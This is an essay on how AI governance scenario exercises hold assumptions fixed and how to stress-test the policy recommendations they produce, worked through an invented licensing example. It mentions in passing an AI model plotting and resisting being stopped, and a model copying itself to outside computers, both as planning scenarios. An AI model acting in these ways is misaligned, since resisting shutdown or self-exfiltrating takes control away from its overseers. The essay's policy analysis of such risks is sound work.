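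Values matter most when people agree on the facts or agree that nobody knows them. Suppose two officials both think there is a 5% chance that takeoff will be fast and catastrophic. One supports a ten-year slowdown because she finds a 5% risk to everyone's life intolerable, while the other opposes it because people who are ill today would almost certainly lose treatments that faster progress would have brought. No forecast can settle that disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such probabilities as a basis for policy because no one has a reliable way to estimate them. They prefer measures that help across many futures, which is partly a judgement about how governments should act when they don't know which future to expect.

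The LessWrong discussion of Plan A contains a similar disagreement between two people who fear superintelligence. When a commenter asked for limits on publishing research, one of the plan's authors replied that this would damage the public's ability to judge the risks, and added that "it's generally bad to restrict speech". Evidence could support or weaken the first reason, but the second is a value judgment. The author was still open to stricter limits if the political will existed and someone could reduce the drawbacks.

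Both camps want to prevent concentrated power, but they disagree about what would cause it. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on models because the restrictions would leave a few companies in control of the technology. Plan A keeps the weights secret but spreads advanced AI across many companies and countries, to prevent one company from winning an unrestricted race.

### Recommendations and the assumptions behind them

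The same check also applies to conclusions. Centre for Future Generations' *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* reports significant transformation in all five scenarios the team examined. Because the team selected these from many possible scenarios, the finding can't show that a business-as-usual future is impossible, though it supports a warning to European policymakers who expect little change.

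The table below gives one recommendation or policy conclusion from each exercise that argues for one, and the fixed factor it depends on most. It leaves out the OECD's and Policy Horizons Canada's futures, which are meant more to explore what might happen than to defend a particular policy.

| Source | Recommendation or conclusion | Fixed factor it most depends on |
|---|---|---|
| UK Government | Governments need to intervene to prevent serious harm | Britain introduces no new AI policy in any future |
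| Centre for Future Generations | Build defences that adapt to new threats | Powerful open-weight models always bring large-scale misuse |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Cooperate internationally to prevent uncontrollable superintelligence | The willingness of states to cooperate |
| World Economic Forum | Adopt nine "no-regret" strategies in any scenario | Relations between the great powers |
| Pavel and colleagues | Maintain American leadership in research and talent | AGI is possible and transformative |
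| Anthropic | Tighten controls on China's access to American chips | Rivals without American chips can't easily copy the best models |
| OpenAI | Track China's progress on chips and its market share abroad | Only two countries can build AI at scale |
| *AI 2027* | Stop using a model that shows signs of plotting | The model does not resist |
| *AI 2040* | Agree on a verified slowdown between the United States and China | Dangerous progress needs large data centres that inspectors can find |
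| Narayanan and Kapoor | Build resilience instead of restricting models | AI spreads slowly enough for institutions to adapt |

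## Testing recommendations by changing the fixed assumptions

Once a reader knows which fixed factor a recommendation depends on, they can change that factor and see whether the recommendation still works. This can take an afternoon by hand or a year with a computer model. The table lists the main methods, roughly from least to most work.

| Test | What the tester does | Rough cost | Worth it when |
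|---|---|---|---|
| "What if" questions | Changes one assumption and asks whether the policy still works | An afternoon | Always |
| Shock test | Adds an unexpected event to an existing scenario | A workshop | A department already uses a set of scenarios |
| Scenario scrutiny | Writes a story in which the policy is tried and every actor responds | Days to weeks | The policy needs several actors to cooperate |
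| Crisis game | Puts officials through an invented emergency | Months | The policy depends on speed, or on who decides |
| Scenario discovery | Runs a computer model over many futures and searches for what the failures have in common | Months, plus a usable model | The decision is expensive and hard to reverse |

Crisis games can also reveal unwritten assumptions. Girven, who works on RAND's Infinite Potential games, writes that they show where experts agree and where their intuitions differ.

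### Writing out how a policy would play out

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a test for a single proposal. The proposal's supporters try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking after each event what happens next. If they can't, the proposal probably has a serious flaw.

Vague goals fail this test quickly. Suppose the goal is to beat China to AGI. The essayist Gwern, whom the group quotes, asks what the winner would do in the year before China catches up. It could hack Chinese AI projects, sell China a licence, or simply enjoy the economic growth. The goal of winning the race doesn't determine which of these very different policies to follow. Retraining programmes have a similar problem. They helped after earlier waves of automation because the machines could not do the new jobs. In a story where AI does all knowledge work, the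 writer has to decide which jobs remain, how many people they can absorb, and how long AI takes to automate those too.

The writer also checks whether the world of the story is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is doing what serves it best, given what the others do and the limits it faces. If two countries sign a treaty and each would gain by cheating, the writer must explain why neither cheats. Similarly, under New York's RAISE Act, a company about to raise billions from investors might prefer paying the small fine to admitting an incident. If every developer in the story reports incidents on time, the writer needs to give them another reason to do so, such as fear of whistleblowers.

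The writer then asks "what if" about each assumption. The group's examples include alignment being much harder than expected, a chief executive who secretly wants to be a dictator, and slower AI progress that gives China time to build its own chip supply chain.

The AI Futures Project found a gap in its own plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could outperform the best programmers, but then noticed that much of the technology for verifying such an agreement did not exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology.

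Some proposals survive the test but matter less than their supporters think. The group tries out liability law at the point in *AI 2027* where OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and finds that the threat of lawsuits hardly affects the choice. It accepts that liability might still do a lot of good against criminal misuse. For a modest policy, the group suggests looking for a future in which the policy makes a difference, then asking how likely that future is and how much the writer had to distort the story to reach it.

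One reader objected that governments often don't follow their interests, and gave President Trump's tariffs as an example. The AI Futures Project replied that equilibrium is only a sanity check, and that a plan that needs a leader to act against his incentives can still be reasonable if its supporters explain why he probably will. This seems right, and the explanation turns a hidden assumption into one that others can dispute. Another reader pointed out that every story also assumes who has the authority to decide and who obeys without being forced. Those assumptions are worth testing with "what if" questions too.

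Scenario scrutiny has risks. People judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, so writers may come to believe their own story. Readers may argue over details that don't affect the conclusion. A good story is also only a minimum standard. The group compares it to the blueprint in a construction bid, which the client should require but which isn't enough to win the contract.

### Adding shocks to existing scenarios

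The UK Government recommends a cheaper test to officials who use its scenarios. They take a scenario, add a shock, and ask whether it makes some futures more likely, how it changes conditions in their field, and what preparations would help. The guidance divides shocks by the expectation they upset:

| What officials expect | Example of the shock |
|---|---|
| A policy will work | Safety checks agreed with leading labs fail, because nobody can evaluate a general system in all its uses |
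| A trend will continue | Big technology companies fall behind a newcomer and don't catch up |
| An event won't happen | Every country supports common safety standards for the AI industry |

The example about big technology companies is useful because it contradicts the UK Government's finding that the frontier will stay highly concentrated. The last example is good news, which is worth including because officials tend to think of shocks as disasters. A department could also waste money preparing for a conflict over standards that never comes.

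Any assumption that a set of scenarios holds fixed can be changed to create a shock. For the World Economic Forum's jobs scenarios, possible shocks include narrowing inequality and an end to trade between two great powers.

The test is limited because the original scenario doesn't include the shock. Officials have to work out what else the shock would change, and two teams may reach different answers. If a blockade of Taiwan is added to a scenario of rapid AI progress, one team might assume that progress stops within months and the other that stockpiled chips last for years.

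Organisations may also discover during a shock that each was relying on another to act. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a public registry to prevent this. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, such as a model that copies itself to outside computers but fails to improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan in advance, naming the trigger, the action and the money or staff set aside for it. The registry's staff would compare the plans to look for gaps. Companies have reason to resist because a published trigger limits what they can do later. However, a ministry could run a small version for its own agencies in a few weeks.

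### An invented example: licensing AI developers

Researchers who plan for AI risk use the term "strategic parameters" for features of the world that determine which strategy works, such as the pace of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment. One actor may be able to change a parameter that another must take as given. For example, a foreign think tank has to accept a country's state capacity as it is, but that country's finance minister can increase it by paying for more inspectors.

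The following example is invented, and its rule is much simpler than reality. A government is considering whether to require AI developers to get a licence before training powerful models. Four yes-or-no factors describe the world: whether AI progress is fast, whether alignment is hard, whether state capacity is high, and whether public support for regulation is strong. Licensing succeeds only if capacity is high and either progress is slow or support is strong. The reasoning is that a regulator needs competent staff, plus either time to keep up or enough public backing to make companies wait.

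Four yes-or-no factors make 16 combinations. Each cell below stands for two of them, one with easy alignment and one with hard alignment.

| | Slow progress, strong support | Slow progress, weak support | Fast progress, strong support | Fast progress, weak support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High capacity | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Low capacity | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Licensing succeeds in 6 of the 16 combinations. If every scenario in a set has a capable government, as in most of the exercises compared above in one way or another, readers see only the top row, where licensing succeeds in 6 of 8 futures. The same rule produces both figures. The next table shows what readers would see with other assumptions held fixed.

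| What the authors hold fixed | Futures in which licensing succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 of 16 |
| High capacity | 6 of 8 |
| Low capacity | 0 of 8 |
| Slow progress | 4 of 8 |
| Fast progress | 2 of 8 |
| Strong support | 4 of 8 |
| Weak support | 2 of 8 |
| Easy alignment | 3 of 8 |
| Hard alignment | 3 of 8 |
| High capacity and strong support | 4 of 4 |

With two assumptions held fixed, licensing appears to work in every future. But holding alignment fixed does no harm, because 3 of 8 is the same share as 6 of 16. Authors who can't vary every factor should leave out one whose omission doesn't change the share.

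Alignment difficulty makes no difference here only because the rule leaves it out. If hard alignment meant that a dangerous system could pass the licensing tests, licensing would succeed in just 3 of 16 combinations, all with easy alignment. Anyone who builds such a table should therefore ask a critic to look for flaws in the rule before relying on the counts.

The example also shows that "what if" questions can miss failures when they change only one factor at a time. In the most favourable future, progress is slow, alignment is easy, capacity is high and support is strong. If one of these factors becomes unfavourable, licensing fails only if that factor is capacity. But licensing also fails if progress becomes fast and support becomes weak together. Changing the factors in pairs takes only six more checks and finds this failure.

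A minister who sees the full table might reasonably still choose licensing, but hire the inspectors first and introduce the licence once they are in place.

### Scenario discovery, step by step

A person can find the pattern by eye among 16 combinations, but not when thirty factors each take many values. Analysts at RAND and elsewhere developed robust decision making for such cases. It uses computer models to find the conditions under which a policy fails, without first estimating which future is most likely. Mengesha argues that methods that begin with a forecast tend to end in deadlock when people can't agree on it, or in overconfidence when they do.

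Scenario discovery is the part of this approach that produces scenarios. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, define the resulting scenarios as sets of future states in which proposed policies miss their goals. This reverses the usual order of work, in which authors write the futures first and test policies on them afterwards. The steps below follow *Scenario discovery*, an online guide based on a 2010 paper by Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert:

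1. Write the policy's goal as a threshold, such as "no unlicensed training run lasts longer than a month".
2. List the uncertain factors and give each a range.
3. Draw many combinations from these ranges, spread widely, and run a computer model of the policy on each.
4. Mark every run that misses the threshold as a failure.
5. Use an algorithm to search for "boxes", which are simple limits on a few factors that enclose many failures. The usual choice, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with a box around every run. It repeatedly trims a thin slice from one side, choosing the slice that most raises the share of failures among the runs left inside.
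6. Choose among the boxes, and test whether they reappear in different samples of the runs and whether any limit could be there by chance.
7. Change the policy to deal with the failures, and run it again.

In the sixth step, the user compares boxes by two numbers, whose formulas appear in *REDS* (2019), a paper on speeding up the method:

- Coverage is the number of failures inside the box divided by all failures.
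- Density is the number of failures inside the box divided by all runs inside it.

A very large box covers every failure but also includes many successes, so it explains little, while a tiny box may contain only failures but miss most of them. The algorithm therefore offers a sequence of boxes, and a person picks one that is easy to understand and balances covering failures against excluding successes.

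In the licensing example, 10 of the 16 combinations are failures. Four possible boxes give these results:

| Box | Combinations inside | Failures inside | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low capacity | 8 | 8 | 100% | 80% |
| Fast progress and weak support | 4 | 4 | 100% | 40% |
| Weak support | 8 | 6 | 75% | 60% |
| Hard alignment | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 50% |

Low capacity and the combination of fast progress with weak support together account for all ten failures. Their coverage adds up to more than 100% because two failures lie in both boxes. The density for hard alignment, 62.5%, equals the share of failures in the whole table, so knowing that alignment is hard does not help the minister predict whether this policy will fail. If the analysts had fixed capacity at high, they would have seen only two of the ten failures and reported, with perfect coverage and density, that fast progress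 with weak support was the only danger.

An early study of climate policy applied this method at full scale. It compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-carbon technology, both together, and neither, using a model with 30 uncertain inputs run over 1,611 futures. All the futures matched the history of 1950 to 2000, but their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Combining the tax and the subsidy was the robust choice by two different measures.

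Nobody seems to have done this for AI governance yet. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, proposes building an open model that generates tens of thousands of futures and that think tanks could adapt. It lists three forms that a crisis over Taiwan could take: a blockade to stop chip exports, a blockade to stop imports the chip factories need, and an invasion to seize the factories. The factories could then be destroyed, keep running under military protection, be captured intact by China, or stand idle because workers stay at home. That makes 12 combinations, while the exercises above mostly leave out a Taiwan crisis or include it in a single form.

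The post also warns that if several think tanks rely on one model, they will share its mistakes, while their plans today fail in different ways. The lack of a good model is probably the bigger obstacle. The climate researchers could discard any version of their model that failed to reproduce fifty years of economic data, but there is no comparable record of governments licensing AI. Scenario discovery is therefore more promising for narrow questions with measurable inputs, such as how many inspectors a regulator needs if developers release models twice as often.

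### Objections to testing more combinations

Officials have time to read about five scenarios, but they don't need to read every combination used to test a recommendation, whether there are 16 or 1,611. The people running the test can examine the combinations and give a minister, for example, two conditions under which licensing fails. *Reinvigorating the Scenario Technique to Expand Uncertainty Consideration* (Trutnevyte, Guivarch and colleagues, 2016) found that in most climate and energy studies with a handful of scenarios, both authors and users considered only some of the uncertainties. The paper aimed to widen the range that authors explore and to help users take it in, and treated these as separate tasks. For AI, a publisher could keep its five futures and add a page on the conditions under which each recommendation fails.

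Counting combinations can also give a false impression of precision. "6 of 16" means a 37.5% chance of success only if all 16 combinations are equally likely, which nobody believes. The counts are more useful for working out what someone must believe to support the policy. If fast progress and strong support each have a 50% chance, and all the factors are independent, licensing has a 75% chance of success when capacity is high. Licensing is then more likely than not to succeed overall only if the chance of high capacity is above two in three. A minister can judge whether that is realistic without an exact estimate.

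Plausibility is harder to deal with, because somebody has to decide which combinations to take seriously, and that decision can determine the result. Suppose an expert argues that a government can't keep high capacity without strong public support, since voters would not pay for it. This removes four combinations, including both of the high-capacity ones in which licensing fails, so licensing succeeds in every high-capacity future that remains. The expert has shown only that the worrying case seems unlikely, not that licensing is safe. No method removes the need for such judgements, but authors can publish each one and report the result with and without it.

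### What to ask for when commissioning an exercise

A constant does much less harm when the authors declare it properly. A sentence such as "the scenarios do not consider policy" is too vague, because readers can't tell which recommendations it affects. A useful declaration gives the value, the reason and the consequences, as in this invented entry for the licensing example:

| Part of the declaration | Entry |
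|---|---|
| Factor and value | State capacity is high in every future: the regulator has 60 technical staff and can halt a training run within a week |
| Reason for fixing it | Five futures left no room to vary it; it is not predetermined |
| Recommendation that depends on it | Licensing, which fails in every future if capacity is low |
| Sign that it has changed | Fewer than 40 posts filled a year after the law passes |
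| Who checks, and when | The audit office, every six months |

Carrying out the last two rows costs money. Mengesha notes that people stop trusting a threshold that triggers false alarms and press to relax it, while one that triggers too late lets harm build up unnoticed. Without funding to maintain the indicators, monitoring shrinks to occasional check-ins that give no warning, so a few indicators that someone watches are better than a long list.

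Anyone commissioning an exercise can put these requirements in the contract:

1. Name the decisions that the scenarios will inform before anyone chooses the axes.
2. Ask for a table that marks each factor as varied, tied or constant, and make sure it includes state capacity and public opinion.
3. Require a declaration like the one above for every constant that a recommendation depends on.
4. Publish the discarded combinations, and separate those the authors thought impossible from those they thought unlikely or uninteresting.
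5. For the factor that matters most to the decision, include two futures that differ in that factor and as little else as possible.
6. For each main recommendation, ask for one future in which it fails. If the authors can't think of one, pay an opponent of the policy to write it.
7. Change the constants one at a time and then in pairs, and report which recommendations no longer hold.
8. Record what AI could do on the day of the workshop, and set a date for replacing that baseline.
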